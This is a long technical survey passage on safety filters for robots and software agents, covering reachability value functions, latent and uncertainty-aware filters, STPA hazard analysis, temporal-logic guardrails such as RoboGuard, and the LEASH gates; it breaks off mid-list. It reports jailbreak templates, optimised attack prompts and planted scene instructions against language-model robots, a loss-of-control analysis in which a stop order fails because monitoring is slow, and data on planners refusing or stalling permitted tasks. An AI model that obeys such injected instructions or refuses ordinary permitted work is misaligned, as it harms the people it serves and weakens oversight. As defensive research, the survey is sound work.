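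Suppose a robot is 0.2 metres from a wall, moving towards it at 1 m/s, and can brake at 2 m/s². It needs 0.25 metres to stop. Under full braking, its speed and distance develop like this:

| Time (s) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (m/s) | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Distance to the wall (m) | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.04 | −0.01 | −0.04 | −0.05 |

The calculation assumes the robot can pass through the wall, so a negative distance is the extra room it needed to stop. The smallest distance is −0.05 metres, and weaker braking would make it more negative, so *V* = −0.05 metres at the start. The real robot would hit the wall at about 0.45 m/s.

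A check of the current distance would raise no alarm because 20 centimetres are still clear. Raising the alarm threshold to 25 centimetres would catch this case, but it would also stop a robot moving at 0.1 m/s, which can brake within a quarter of a centimetre.

A computer doesn't have to try every policy to find *V*, because *V* satisfies a Bellman equation, which relates the value of a state to the values one step later:

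*V*(*s*) = min{ ℓ(*s*), max over actions *a* of *V*(*f*(*s*, *a*)) }

Here *f*(*s*, *a*) is the next state. In the table, *V* at the final state is −0.05. One step earlier, it is the smaller of −0.04 and −0.05. Repeating this calculation back to the first column gives −0.05 there too, even though the present margin is 0.20. Reinforcement learning normally adds up rewards, so later successes can make up for a crash, but they can't raise a minimum.

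A switching filter can use *V* for both its monitor and its fallback. The monitor accepts the nominal action only if it would lead to a state where *V* is above a small threshold δ. Otherwise, the fallback chooses the action that leads to the state with the highest *V*.

### Why the equation needs a discount

The Bellman equation also has wrong solutions. Set *V* to −10 everywhere, lower than any margin, and the right-hand side is −10 too, so the equation holds. A learning algorithm that starts from too low a guess may therefore never correct it. Fisac and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2019, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

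*V*(*s*) = (1 − γ) ℓ(*s*) + γ min{ ℓ(*s*), max over *a* of *V*(*f*(*s*, *a*)) }

Each update now multiplies the largest gap between any two guesses by at most γ. Repeated updates therefore lead to the same solution from any starting guess, which makes the problem suitable for reinforcement learning.

The discount distorts *V* by giving the present margin extra weight. For the robot in the table, γ = 0.99 gives a value of about −0.045 metres, close to the true −0.05. With γ = 0.9 the value is slightly above zero, so a robot that is certain to crash would count as safe. Designers therefore bring γ close to 1. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) raise γ from 0.85 to 0.9999 while training a filter for a robot arm.

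### Replacing the equations of motion with a world model

An exact solver stores *V* at every point on a grid of states. With 100 values per variable, a car described by its position and heading needs a million points, and a car described by five variables needs ten billion. The solver also needs equations of motion and a formula for the margin, and neither exists for sweets sliding out of a bag.

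In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) learn both from recordings. They call the result a latent safety filter and build it in five steps.

1. Engineers record camera images and the robot's actions, including runs that fail. A person marks the images that show a failure. This is much easier than stating how close each image is to one.
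2. They train a world model on the recordings. Its encoder compresses each image into a latent state, a list of 544 numbers in one experiment, and its dynamics model predicts the next latent state from the present one and an action. The encoder also receives the previous prediction, so the latent state can carry information such as speed that a single image lacks.
3. They train a classifier on the marked images. Its output serves as the margin function ℓ, negative for latent states that look like failures.
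4. A reinforcement learning algorithm practises inside the world model. It starts from recorded situations, tries actions, and uses the predicted latent states to learn *V* and a fallback policy. The real robot doesn't have to fail again during this stage.
5. At run time, the filter encodes the current image, predicts the effect of the nominal action and switches to the fallback if *V* is too low.

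The learned *V* is an approximation, since an exact solution over 544 variables is out of reach.

An overlapping team later tested the original filtering method in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025), on a simulated car that had to steer around two round obstacles using only images and its heading. The nominal policy alone avoided a collision in 41% of 100 runs, and adding the filter raised this to 97%.

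They also tested a hardware task from the original work, in which a Franka arm picks up an open bag of Skittles without spilling them. The nominal policy had learned from both safe and unsafe demonstrations. In 60 trials from three starting positions, it spilled the sweets in 62% and lifted the bag safely in 38%. With a switching filter, the arm spilled nothing but still succeeded in only 38% of trials, because in the rest it never lifted the bag. This filter used a margin function from the team's improved training method, so the original design may perform worse than this result suggests. Sixty trials without a spill are also consistent with a true spill rate of up to about 5%.

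A filter trained this way guards against one kind of failure. *AnySafe* (2025) lets a user specify the failure at run time with an image of it. During training, the algorithm draws images from the recordings and treats each as a possible constraint, so *V* depends on both the image and the latent state.

### Treating unfamiliar predictions as a hazard

A world model can be badly wrong about situations that its training data doesn't cover. In one of Seo and colleagues' simulations, no recorded run entered a forbidden rectangle. When they made the model predict a drive into it, the predicted images showed the car jumping to a safe spot outside. A value function trained on such predictions rates dangerous actions as safe.

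Their filter, UNISafe, adds a measure of how unfamiliar each prediction is. A set of five to ten small networks learns to predict the next latent state, each giving a mean and a spread. The measure is

*u* = *H*(all predictions pooled) − average of *H*(each prediction)

where *H* is an entropy, a number that grows with the spread. If the outcome is random but familiar, every network gives the same broad prediction, pooling adds nothing and *u* is zero. If the networks have seen too little data, they tend to give different predictions, so the pool is broader than its members and *u* is large.

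The new margin function is min{ ℓ(*z*), κ(ε − *u*) }, where *z* is the latent state, κ is a positive constant and ε is a threshold. It is negative when the classifier labels *z* as a failure or when *u* exceeds ε. The rest of the method stays the same, so the fallback learns to steer away from unfamiliar situations before it reaches them.

Seo and colleagues set ε by conformal prediction, which derives a threshold from held-out examples (30 runs in their hardware test). This guarantees, with a probability of at least 90%, that at least 90% of the predictions in a new run of the same kind will stay below ε. The guarantee limits false alarms in familiar situations, but not the number of dangerous predictions that fall below the threshold, because there are no examples of unfamiliar situations for calibrating such a limit.

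In a simulated test, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The figures are percentages of episodes, and the main test used 1,000 starting positions.

| Nominal policy | Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned by trial and error | none | 58 | 41 | 1 |
| | latent filter | 68 | 30 | 1 |
| | UNISafe | 72 | 20 | 8 |
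| Learned from 200 safe demonstrations | none | 52 | 44 | 4 |
| | latent filter | 42 | 51 | 7 |
| | UNISafe | 57 | 15 | 28 |

For the policy that learned from demonstrations, the plain latent filter increased failures. In theory a reachability filter works with any nominal policy, but a learned *V* is reliable only near the situations it was trained on. UNISafe reduced failures for both policies but left more episodes unfinished. It overrode about 38% of actions with each policy, whereas the plain filter overrode less than 10%.

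UNISafe's advantage over the plain filter depends on gaps in the training data. On a simulated car, Seo and colleagues trained both filters on 1,000 careful runs plus a varying number of random ones, and compared each *V* with an exact grid solution. They scored the filters by balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on safe states and the accuracy on unsafe states. With no random runs, the plain filter scored 0.50, no better than guessing, and UNISafe scored 0.84. With 500 random runs, both scored 0.97.

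Seo and colleagues ran the hardware test on a Franka arm playing Jenga, using training data from 720 runs, 90 of them failures. They replayed the commands from 50 runs in which the tower had collapsed, this time with a filter in place. They had raised the plain latent filter's threshold from 0.05 to 0.2 to compensate for its inflated values, but the tower still fell in 82% of replays with that filter, compared with 8% with UNISafe.

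This is strong evidence that modelling uncertainty helps in that narrow setting, where the tower had the same arrangement of blocks throughout. Every replayed run had ended in a collapse, so the results don't measure how often the filter would interrupt safe play.

Seo and colleagues add a rule that the robot halts and asks for help when even the fallback action has an unfamiliar outcome. In their demonstration, the arm kept working when they changed the colour of the target block but stopped when they made larger changes to the scene.

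### When the predictions agree but are wrong

Networks trained on the same data can make the same error, which keeps *u* small. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) demonstrated this with a simulated car that travelled 1.5 times as fast on a slippery patch as it had in training. UNISafe's measure stayed low across the whole area, and the car hit an obstacle.

Their own filter measures the world model's error directly, by comparing the predicted latent state at each step with the one the encoder infers from the new image. It calculates a radius from the recent errors and searches all latent states within that radius of the next prediction for the lowest *V*. It allows the nominal action only if the action passes the safety check with this pessimistic value. While the world model predicts well, the radius is small and the filter rarely intervenes. On the slippery patch, the errors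 grew, the pessimistic value fell, and the filter steered the car away in time.

The radius grows after a prediction error exceeds it and otherwise shrinks slightly. Cao and Bansal prove that, with high probability, the errors exceed the radius in only a limited share of steps. The theorem covers the world model's prediction errors, so it gives no bound on collisions. It also relies on a maximum radius calibrated on earlier runs and assumes that new runs resemble them. A slippery floor that never appeared in those runs breaks this assumption, though the filter may still help in practice. The filter reacts only to errors that have already happened, so it can't help if the first bad prediction is enough to cause a failure.

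### From switching to smooth correction

The stalled arm in the Skittles test shows a drawback of switching to the fallback, which can avoid a spill but can't lift the bag. A CBF filter with *V* as its barrier function would instead change the nominal action as little as possible. An exact *V* satisfies the barrier condition throughout the safe set, but Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues found that the *V* in existing latent filters is unsuitable as a barrier function for two reasons.

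One factor is the margin function. A classifier's output jumps from clearly safe to clearly failed at the boundary and is almost flat elsewhere, and *V* has the same shape. In a calculation for the simulated car with exact dynamics, nearly all candidate actions received the same high value until the car was close to failure, so the filter had no basis for choosing a slightly safer action early on. With a smooth margin function, about half of the same actions scored as less safe.

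A theorem in the paper makes the connection precise. If *L*ℓ is the steepest slope of the margin function, the slope of *V* is at most

*L*ℓ · max{ 1, (1 − γ)/(1 − γ*L*f) }

where *L*f is the most that one step of the dynamics can stretch the difference between two states. A gentle margin function therefore ensures a gentle *V*. The theorem requires γ*L*f to be below 1, so when γ is close to 1 it applies only if neighbouring states barely drift apart. A collapsing tower, for example, would violate that.

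The other reason is that the learning algorithm collects its training data by following the fallback policy, which may never grasp the bag. The algorithm's estimates of *V* are therefore poor for the actions that a task-oriented policy proposes, which are the actions a CBF filter has to compare.

Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues change the training in both respects. They add a penalty that needs no extra labels and pushes the slope of ℓ towards a chosen value along straight lines between safe and failed latent states. They also draw half of the practice runs from a task-oriented policy. At run time, their filter, LatentCBF, samples thousands of actions, discards those that violate the barrier condition and executes the remaining one closest to the nominal action. If no sample qualifies, the fallback takes over. The filter evaluates 7,600 samples in about 10 milliseconds.

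On the simulated car, the slope penalty cut the largest one-step jump in the margin from 1.2 to 0.17, and none of the 100 filtered runs had a collision. The average correction was 45% smaller than with a switching filter that used the same value function, and about 27% smaller than with the original switching filter.

The Skittles test gave a clearer result. For each starting position, the table shows the percentage of trials in which the arm lifted the bag without a spill.

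| Filter | Nominal policy always spills | Nominal policy never spills | Nominal policy varies | All trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 15 | 38 |
| Switching | 10 | 100 | 5 | 38 |
| CBF without the slope penalty | 0 | 100 | 15 | 38 |
| LatentCBF | 100 | 100 | 40 | 80 |

None of the filtered trials ended in a spill. The slope penalty accounts for all of the improvement over the unmodified CBF, since both versions used the mixed training data. In a separate test with a fixed unsafe lifting motion, a version trained without the mixed data moved erratically and spilled in 20% of trials. LatentCBF still stalled in 60% of trials from the most variable starting position, partly because its corrections moved the arm into situations that were not in the nominal policy's training data.

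### What is lost when *V* is learned

With an exact *V*, a reachability filter keeps the system safe indefinitely from any state in the safe set. With a learned *V*, any of several errors can void this guarantee. If the classifier mistakes a spilled bag for an intact one, ℓ is positive in a failed state and *V* doesn't reflect the failure. If the world model wrongly predicts that a leaning tower will stay up, *V* is too high for every action that makes the tower lean. And if the learning algorithm has not converged, *V* can be wrong even with a perfect classifier and world model. The threshold δ provides some buffer, but designers set it by experiment, without proof that it exceeds the combined error.

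Some recent work tries to bound these errors. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) describes a 2025 result by Lutkus and colleagues, which shows that a barrier function on the latent state protects the real system if it keeps a distance from the unsafe set proportional to the largest error of the latent dynamics. An earlier paper by Mootz and colleagues adds a margin for information that the encoder discards, because many real states can share one latent state and the filter has to allow for the least safe of them. Calculating either margin requires the true state, which a robot with only cameras doesn't have.

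Mootz and colleagues therefore also give a bound that needs only recorded outcomes. They call an action a hazard if the fallback can no longer recover after it. They score held-out hazards and use the scores to set the filter's threshold so that a new hazard passes with a probability of at most, say, 5%. The bound holds however poor the encoder or classifier is, because a worse classifier only makes the filter refuse more safe actions.

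The bound requires more data at lower levels. A level of 5% requires at least 19 independent hazards, and a level of 0.1% requires 999. If Seo and colleagues had set aside all 90 of their failed Jenga runs and taken one hazard from each, they could have reached a level no lower than about 1.1%.

The bound also applies to a single step, so at the 5% level, if a policy proposes 20 hazards over a long job, the filter could miss one on average. The proof assumes that new hazards resemble the held-out ones and that the fallback reliably recovers from every state counted as recoverable. The second assumption is hard to meet because the fallback policies for the bag and the tower are learned.

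A strict threshold can make the filter refuse many safe actions, and a better classifier can't always prevent this. If the encoder drops the position of an obstacle, the filter may be unable to distinguish a safe push from a dangerous one, so it must refuse or accept both. Mootz and colleagues measure this overlap by sorting recorded transitions into cells of similar latent states and actions, then computing the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains a hazard. If 30 of 100 safe transitions share a cell with a hazard, a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least those 30 to exclude every recorded hazard.

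They used this measure to compare three designs in a simulated navigation task, in which a robot had to get past a block that it could see only by camera. One design trained a classifier on the world model's existing latent state, another added the safety labels to the world model's own training, and the third gave the filter a separate encoder trained only on safety labels. The separate encoder had the lowest overlap. At the same error level, its filter rejected the fewest safe actions and let the robot reach the most goals.

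## Writing down what counts as unsafe

The filters in the previous section learned what a spill or a fallen tower looks like from images that a person had labeled. A household robot or an office assistant can do harm in many more ways, and a filter prevents only the harm that its constraint describes. Engineers can derive constraints from a hazard analysis, write them as logical formulas, or have a language model infer them from the scene.

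### Hazard analysis

Traditional hazard analysis identifies components that can fail and estimates how likely each failure is. In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) argue that this misses accidents in which every component meets its requirements. One of their examples is the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground. The software requirements didn't cover the false signal that the sensors also gave when the legs unfolded, and the engines stopped 40 metres above the surface.

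System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats safety as a control problem. A controller can be a person, program or organisation that acts on a process and receives feedback. In an introduction to the method, Thomas (2020) divides it into four steps. Analysts first list the losses to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who controls what, identify control actions that would be unsafe, and work out how each could happen.

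*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a calendar agent that resolves scheduling conflicts. It has three tools, for listing events, changing an event and sending an email. The user could lose privacy, and the other attendees could miss a change. In the diagram, the user instructs the agent, the agent commands the calendar and the mail system, and both return results. Thomas (2013) lists four ways a control action can be hazardous, and each has a counterpart in this example.

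| Hazardous control action | Calendar agent |
|---|---|
| A necessary command is missing | It moves a meeting and tells nobody |
| The command itself is unsafe | Its email to a colleague gives the user's medical appointment as the reason for the move |
| The command comes too early or too late | The email arrives after people have gathered for the meeting |
| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | It emails two of the five attendees and stops |

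The agent can send the unsafe email without an attacker or a broken part. It lists all events to find the conflict, so the appointment's title is in the model's context when it writes to the colleague. Doshi and colleagues turn the two losses into rules that a program can check. An email must leave out any information private from its recipient, and the agent must email every attendee immediately after each change.

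Doshi and colleagues tested the rules on a model of the agent in Alloy, a tool that searches every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. Without the rules, Alloy quickly found a leak. With them, it found none, and the agent could still reschedule a meeting and notify people. The result covers only the model, because they had not yet built the software that would enforce the rules on a running agent. It also assumes that the privacy labels are correct. If the calendar labels the appointment as public, the agent can leak it without breaking a rule.

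STPA can also cover the organisation around an agent. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied it and two related methods to a coding agent inside a generic AI company reconstructed from public documents. One hazard they list is a mismatch between the safeguards and the model's actual capabilities. Negating it gives the constraint that the safeguards must match or exceed those capabilities at all times. No sensor measures capabilities the way a range finder measures distance, so a constraint like this is more useful to managers than to a filter. They also found that a correct order to stop can fail because monitoring takes too long.

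Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts working from the same sources would plausibly draw a different diagram and find different hazards. A language model can speed up the analysis, but it can also make mistakes that affect safety. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) therefore applies STPA to a tool that uses a language model in this way, treating the model, the checks on its output and the engineer on call as controllers. This yields 29 principles, each tied to a point in the tool's code. Leveson and Thomas report that in all comparisons so far, STPA found every scenario that older methods found and many more. These results support using STPA, but its longer list of hazards can still be incomplete.

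### Rules about time

Many safety rules concern the order of events, which temporal logic can express. It adds operators such as "always" and "until" to ordinary logic. For example, the rule "while carrying a knife, stay 1 metre from people" becomes

always (carrying a knife → distance to the nearest person ≥ 1 m)

where the arrow means "if … then". A run satisfies the formula if the statement in brackets holds at every step. An empty-handed robot can therefore come as close as it likes.

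Rules of this form work with the filters from the previous sections. The margin can be defined as the distance minus 1 metre while the robot holds the knife, and as a fixed positive number otherwise. The safety value function measures the smallest margin in a run, and the run obeys the rule exactly when that margin is zero or more. A reachability filter with this margin would also stop the robot from picking up the knife while somebody stands within a metre.

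The formula "*p* until *q*" requires *q* to become true eventually and *p* to hold at every step before then. So "the gripper stays closed until the cup is on the coaster" also requires the cup to reach the coaster. A filter that only blocks actions can prevent an early release, but it can't make the robot move the cup there.

Some rules depend on the past. A hot pan may look the same as a cold one, so a robot that must not hand over a recently heated pan has to remember that the pan was heated. Engineers translate the formula for such a rule into an automaton, a machine with a finite number of states that records which relevant events have happened. The automaton's state then becomes part of the system's state.

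Translating a rule into logic makes it precise but does not ensure that it is right. Under the knife rule, a robot standing still breaks the rule if a person walks up to it. The rule also prevents the robot from ever handing anyone a knife, and may make it useless in a narrow kitchen. If the knife lies on a tray that the robot is carrying, the perception software may report only the tray, and the rule then does not apply.

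### RoboGuard

A rule such as "do not harm anyone" covers more situations than the knife rule, but no program can check it directly. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, which uses a language model to translate general rules into specific ones for the robot's surroundings.

1. The designer writes the rules in English and describes the commands that the robot accepts. The experiments used three rules, which were to respect privacy, not to harm anyone physically and to avoid hazardous areas.
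2. As the robot moves, its mapping software updates a graph of the regions it can enter and the objects it has seen.
3. A separate language model receives the rules, the commands and the graph, but never the user's request, so a hostile user can't address it directly. It reasons through each rule and writes temporal-logic formulas about commands and places, such as "always not (go to region 2)" if region 2 is a hazardous area.
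4. A program joins the formulas with "and", builds an automaton from them and runs the proposed plan through it. If the automaton ends in an accepting state, the robot carries out the plan. Otherwise RoboGuard replaces it with one that satisfies the formulas.

Ravichandran and colleagues say that the last step follows the user's plan as far as safety permits. But their published algorithm returns either the whole proposed plan or the safety specification alone. They prove that the output satisfies the formulas no matter what plan the robot's own language model proposes.

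Their simulated tests used seven harmful tasks, such as blocking an emergency exit or colliding with a person. Each had ten wordings and three types of surroundings, for 210 trials per row. Ten harmless tasks served as a comparison. The robot's planner and RoboGuard's language model were both GPT-4o.

| Request | Carried out without RoboGuard (%) | Carried out with RoboGuard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless task | 100 | 100 |
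| Harmful task, asked for plainly | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| Harmful task, in a template meant to get past refusals | 82.3 | 0.9 |
| Harmful task, with a prompt optimised by an attack program | 92.3 | 2.3 |
| The same program, optimising against the guarded robot | – | 2.5 |
| The same program, with full sight of RoboGuard and the map | – | 5.2 |

On a real wheeled robot, 35 optimised attack prompts all succeeded without RoboGuard and all failed with it. The robot completed ten harmless tasks in both cases. Zero successes in 35 independent trials would still be consistent with a true attack success rate of up to about 8%, and these trials may not be independent because the prompts are variations on only seven requests.

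The program enforces the formulas exactly, so the remaining failures came from formulas that were missing or wrong. For instance, some tests depended on recognising that a hammer can be a weapon. In one set of environments, attacks succeeded in 4.3% of trials when the language model reasoned step by step before writing the formulas, and in 12.8% when it didn't. The theorem doesn't cover these errors, because it takes the formulas as given.

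RoboGuard also depends on the robot's map. In one demonstration, the robot was told to find a person and drive into them. The map showed no people at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore, and it added a rule against hitting the person once the robot had seen someone. This works if the robot still has room to stop, but the formulas contain no speeds or braking distances. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of logic may not suit tasks in which the dynamics are critical to safety.

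### From a scene to a barrier function

RoboGuard allows or forbids whole commands, but a robot arm may cause harm through the route it takes, for example by carrying a full cup over a laptop on the way to the table. The arm hits nothing, so a filter that only prevents collisions will not intervene.

Brunke, Zhang and colleagues proposed a semantic safety filter for such cases in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (2025). The robot builds a three-dimensional map with each object labeled. A language model then infers which spatial relations and movements would be unsafe, such as holding a cup of water above a laptop or tilting the cup. The software turns these into barrier constraints, and the filter corrects the robot's commands as described earlier. AEGIS, by comparison, uses its model only to name one obstacle.

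For example, suppose the laptop fits inside a circle with a radius of 0.2 metres and the designer adds 0.1 metres for splashes. If *r* is the horizontal distance from the cup to the centre of the laptop, the barrier function is *h* = *r* − 0.3. With α = 1 per second, a cup at *r* = 0.4 metres can approach at no more than 0.1 m/s, whatever its height. An empty cup would also have to go around the laptop, though it poses no spill risk. If the map labels the laptop as a tray, the language model may not identify the danger, and the cup can pass over the laptop. Ravichandran and colleagues also object that the method offers no way to edit the constraints while the robot runs.

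A language model could also write the barrier function itself. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance*, call this unreliable because many functions describe the same safe set but lead to very different behaviour. The functions below illustrate this for the robot that must stay at least 0.2 metres from a wall. Each is zero at 0.2 metres and positive beyond it, and α is again 1 per second.

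| Barrier function | Speed limit half a metre from the wall |
|---|---|
| *d* − 0.2 | 0.30 m/s |
| *d*² − 0.04 | 0.21 m/s |
| (*d* − 0.2)³ | 0.10 m/s |

The third function is flawed, although it looks the most cautious, because its slope is zero at 0.2 metres. On that line, the barrier condition becomes 0 ≥ 0 for every command. If a disturbance pushed the robot exactly onto the line, the filter would let it drive towards the wall at any speed.

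A program can check for such flaws before the robot uses the function. It can test whether the function is zero at the boundary of the intended set, whether its slope there is nonzero, and whether every state has an available command that satisfies the condition. The last test is the hardest for a robot with many joints, because the number of states to cover grows quickly with the number of joints. A function can pass all three tests and still protect the wrong set, for instance because the language model wrote 0.2 metres where the user needed 0.5.

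Wang, Deng and colleagues therefore have the language model write only the safe set, and compute the rest from a model of the system. Let Ψ be the probability that the system stays in the set for a fixed number of steps, given the current estimate of unknowns such as road friction. If the user tolerates a risk of ε, each command must satisfy

(expected Ψ at the next step − Ψ now) / Δ*t* ≥ −*a*(Ψ now − (1 − ε))

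where Δ*t* is the length of a step and *a* is a constant between 0 and 1. This is the barrier condition with a probability in place of a distance. With ε = 0.05, *a* = 0.5 and steps of one second, a system at Ψ = 0.97 may choose only commands that keep the expected next value at 0.96 or more. Two formulas for the same set give the same Ψ, so the wording of the formula no longer matters.

They prove that if Ψ starts above 1 − ε and every command satisfies the condition, the expected value of Ψ never falls below 1 − ε. This is an average over possible runs, so Ψ can be lower in a particular run. They tested the method on a simulated car keeping its lane on slippery roads. Between runs, a language model receives the driving data and the user's latest instruction and can revise the set. The model can correct a mistake in the set this way, but the theorem applies to whatever set is in use, mistaken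 or not.

### RoboRisk and LEASH

Some designers use a model to judge each action directly instead of using a formula. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents such a system and a benchmark for testing it, called RoboRisk. The benchmark has 92 simulated tasks and 13 for a physical arm, in five categories.

| Category | Simulated / physical tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task-level refusal | 29 / 3 | The user asks the robot to put a phone into water |
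| Plan repair | 21 / 4 | A laptop lies on the direct path of a full cup |
| Execution-time hazard | 15 / 2 | A cat jumps into the basket where the robot is about to put a dumbbell |
| Injection | 12 / 2 | A note in the scene tells the robot to do something dangerous |
| Sequential memory | 15 / 2 | The user asks for a pan that was heated in an earlier round |

Human reviewers labelled every run as harm, safe success or safe but incomplete. The harm label also covered dangerous situations that caused no damage, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand.

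LEASH gives the robot's planning model a written policy of 13 safety rules and adds three gates that apply the same rules. The task gate checks the request and can end the task. The action gate checks each proposed action before it starts. The commit gate checks again just before the gripper opens or pours, because the scene may have changed during a long movement. When the action gate or the commit gate rejects an action, the planner has to find another way or stop.

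Each gate sends camera images, the rules and the proposal to Jev, a fast model that returns a safety score between 0 and 1. The task and action gates approve proposals that score above 0.5, and the commit gate approves those that score above 0.3. Zhu and colleagues offer no theorem that relates these scores to the probability of harm. The gates therefore have no formal guarantee, not even a conditional one like a barrier function's.

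The table gives results before and after adding LEASH, as percentages of runs. There were 276 simulated runs per entry and 13 physical ones.

| Planner | Harm, simulated | Safe success, simulated | Harm, physical | Safe success, physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2 → 0.0 | 79.0 → 80.8 | 15.4 → 0.0 | 69.2 → 84.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5 → 1.4 | 72.1 → 78.6 | 38.5 → 0.0 | 46.2 → 84.6 |
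| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2 → 12.7 | 23.2 → 51.1 | not run | not run |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1 → 5.8 | 75.0 → 79.7 | 15.4 → 0.0 | 61.5 → 84.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | not run | not run | 23.1 → 0.0 | 53.8 → 84.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | not run | not run | 76.9 → 38.5 | 23.1 → 53.8 |

The gates reduced harm for every planner and, for the two that Zhu and colleagues timed, increased running time by less than 2% on average. The zero harm rates on the physical arm are uncertain, because 13 runs without harm are consistent with a true harm rate of up to about 20%. The weakest planners still did harm in many runs, partly because they moved the arm erratically. GPT-6 Luna was so unpredictable in preliminary trials that Zhu and colleagues did not run it on the physical arm.

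The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the gates. The unprotected planners never saw the 13 rules, and no planner had the rules without the gates. Jev's task gate stopped only about half of the unsafe requests in simulation. When OpenAI's Decisions API replaced Jev, the task gate stopped 4 of 87 requests in the refusal category, yet GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol still did no harm on those tasks. For capable planners, the written rules seem to account for most of the benefit on those tasks.

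The action gate's reported accuracy, above 99.9% for the same two planners, also needs careful reading because Zhu and colleagues could score only the actions it approved. Blocked actions never ran. By this measure, even a gate that approved everything would score well with a planner that rarely proposes anything harmful. With GPT-6 Luna as the planner, 25 to 33 unsafe actions got past the gate, depending on the reviewing model.

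Caution also led planners to complete fewer tasks. In the simulated memory tasks, GPT-6 Astra did no harm with or without LEASH, but its rate of safe success fell from 66.7% to 48.9% when LEASH was added. On the physical arm, no planner safely completed either of the two tasks that involved moving a blade near a person's hand, with a mannequin's arm standing in for the person's. Most planners declined these tasks even without LEASH, although some had performed similar ones in simulation. Those that declined started at once when Zhu and colleagues replaced the mannequin's arm with a phone or a power strip.

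### Can anyone specify harm in an open world?

Zhu and colleagues wrote a program to detect harm in each simulated task. They concluded they couldn't define every possible hazard in advance, so a person checked every run and decided its label. Researchers have disagreed since at least 2024 about whether this difficulty rules out formal guarantees.

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues argued for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees. Their approach combines a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification according to the model. A barrier function filter is a small example, with equations of motion as the model and a safe set as the specification.

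Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols and applies to the world only as far as its model and measurements are accurate. He doubted that adequate models would exist for the threats that matter most. Anyone can check a robot's distance from a wall with a tape measure, but proving that a biscuit will not harm an allergic child would require a model of the child's body. RoboRisk instead counts it as unsafe to serve a food whose label lists the allergen that the user named. A program could check that, but it would miss an allergen that the label omits.

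One answer to Dickson is that all engineering has this problem. Bridge calculations also describe a model of the bridge, and they are useful because engineers state the assumptions behind them and inspectors can test those assumptions. This answer is convincing when the assumptions are few and measurable, but less so for an agent with many tools in an open environment. A harm that nobody thought of appears in neither the specification nor the list of assumptions, so an inspector has nothing to test.

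Later proposals for software agents make narrower claims. Doshi and colleagues limit theirs to agents built for one task, on the grounds that it is hard to state precise safety requirements for a general-purpose agent. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) verifies only the actions that are critical to safety, rather than formalising everything an agent does. This approach concedes much of Dickson's point but keeps proofs where they are practical. For example, a program can prove that no email goes out without the user's confirmation, but a person or another model must still judge whether a confirmed email is tactless or misleading.

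## Safety filters for software agents

A program can check each email separately to see whether the user has confirmed it. A budget is harder to enforce because whether an order stays within it can depend on what the agent does several steps later. The reachability calculation that protects robots also works for software limits of this kind.

### Two removals before checkout

Suppose an agent's shopping cart holds items at $30, $25, $20, $15 and $10, a total of $100. The order may cost at most $50, and the agent can remove two items before checkout. The state consists of the items in the cart and the number of removals left. The filter computes the margin, $50 minus the total, only at checkout. If it did so after every click, the $100 cart would count as a failure from the start, because the safety value function keeps the smallest margin of a run.

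The best the agent can do is remove the $30 and $25 items, which leaves $45 and a margin of +$5. The table shows the best result still possible after each first removal.

| First item removed | Cart total afterwards | Best total at checkout | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | $70 | $45 | +$5 |
| $25 | $75 | $45 | +$5 |
| $20 | $80 | $50 | $0 |
| $15 | $85 | $55 | −$5 |
| $10 | $90 | $60 | −$10 |

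Removing the $10 item makes failure certain, so a filter that looks ahead would reject that click. The filter can't scale the click down, so it has to substitute a different action. A suitable fallback is to remove the most expensive item left, which always gives the lowest total for a fixed number of removals.

The calculation is only as accurate as the information on the page. If the shop adds a $6 delivery charge at checkout, the lowest possible total is $51, and nothing the agent chose could have kept the cart within budget.

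### How ReGuard learns to look ahead

The states of a whole website are harder to list than those of a five-item cart, so ReGuard, the filter that Pandya and colleagues built, learns the safety value function from text. Its latent state encodes the most recent observations and actions that fit in the model's context window. Several real situations can produce the same text, but Pandya and colleagues simplify by assuming that each latent state represents only one.

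The training signal comes from outcomes. A simulator tracks the true state and calculates the margin in metres or dollars, so an action that sounds cautious gets a low value if the car then crashes. Training and use involve four steps.

1. The starting point is Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a language model with about a billion parameters. Such a model writes by giving each of 128,256 tokens (words or pieces of words) a score and choosing among the high scorers. ReGuard treats each score as a safety value, meaning the smallest margin to expect if the model picks that token and then acts as safely as it can.
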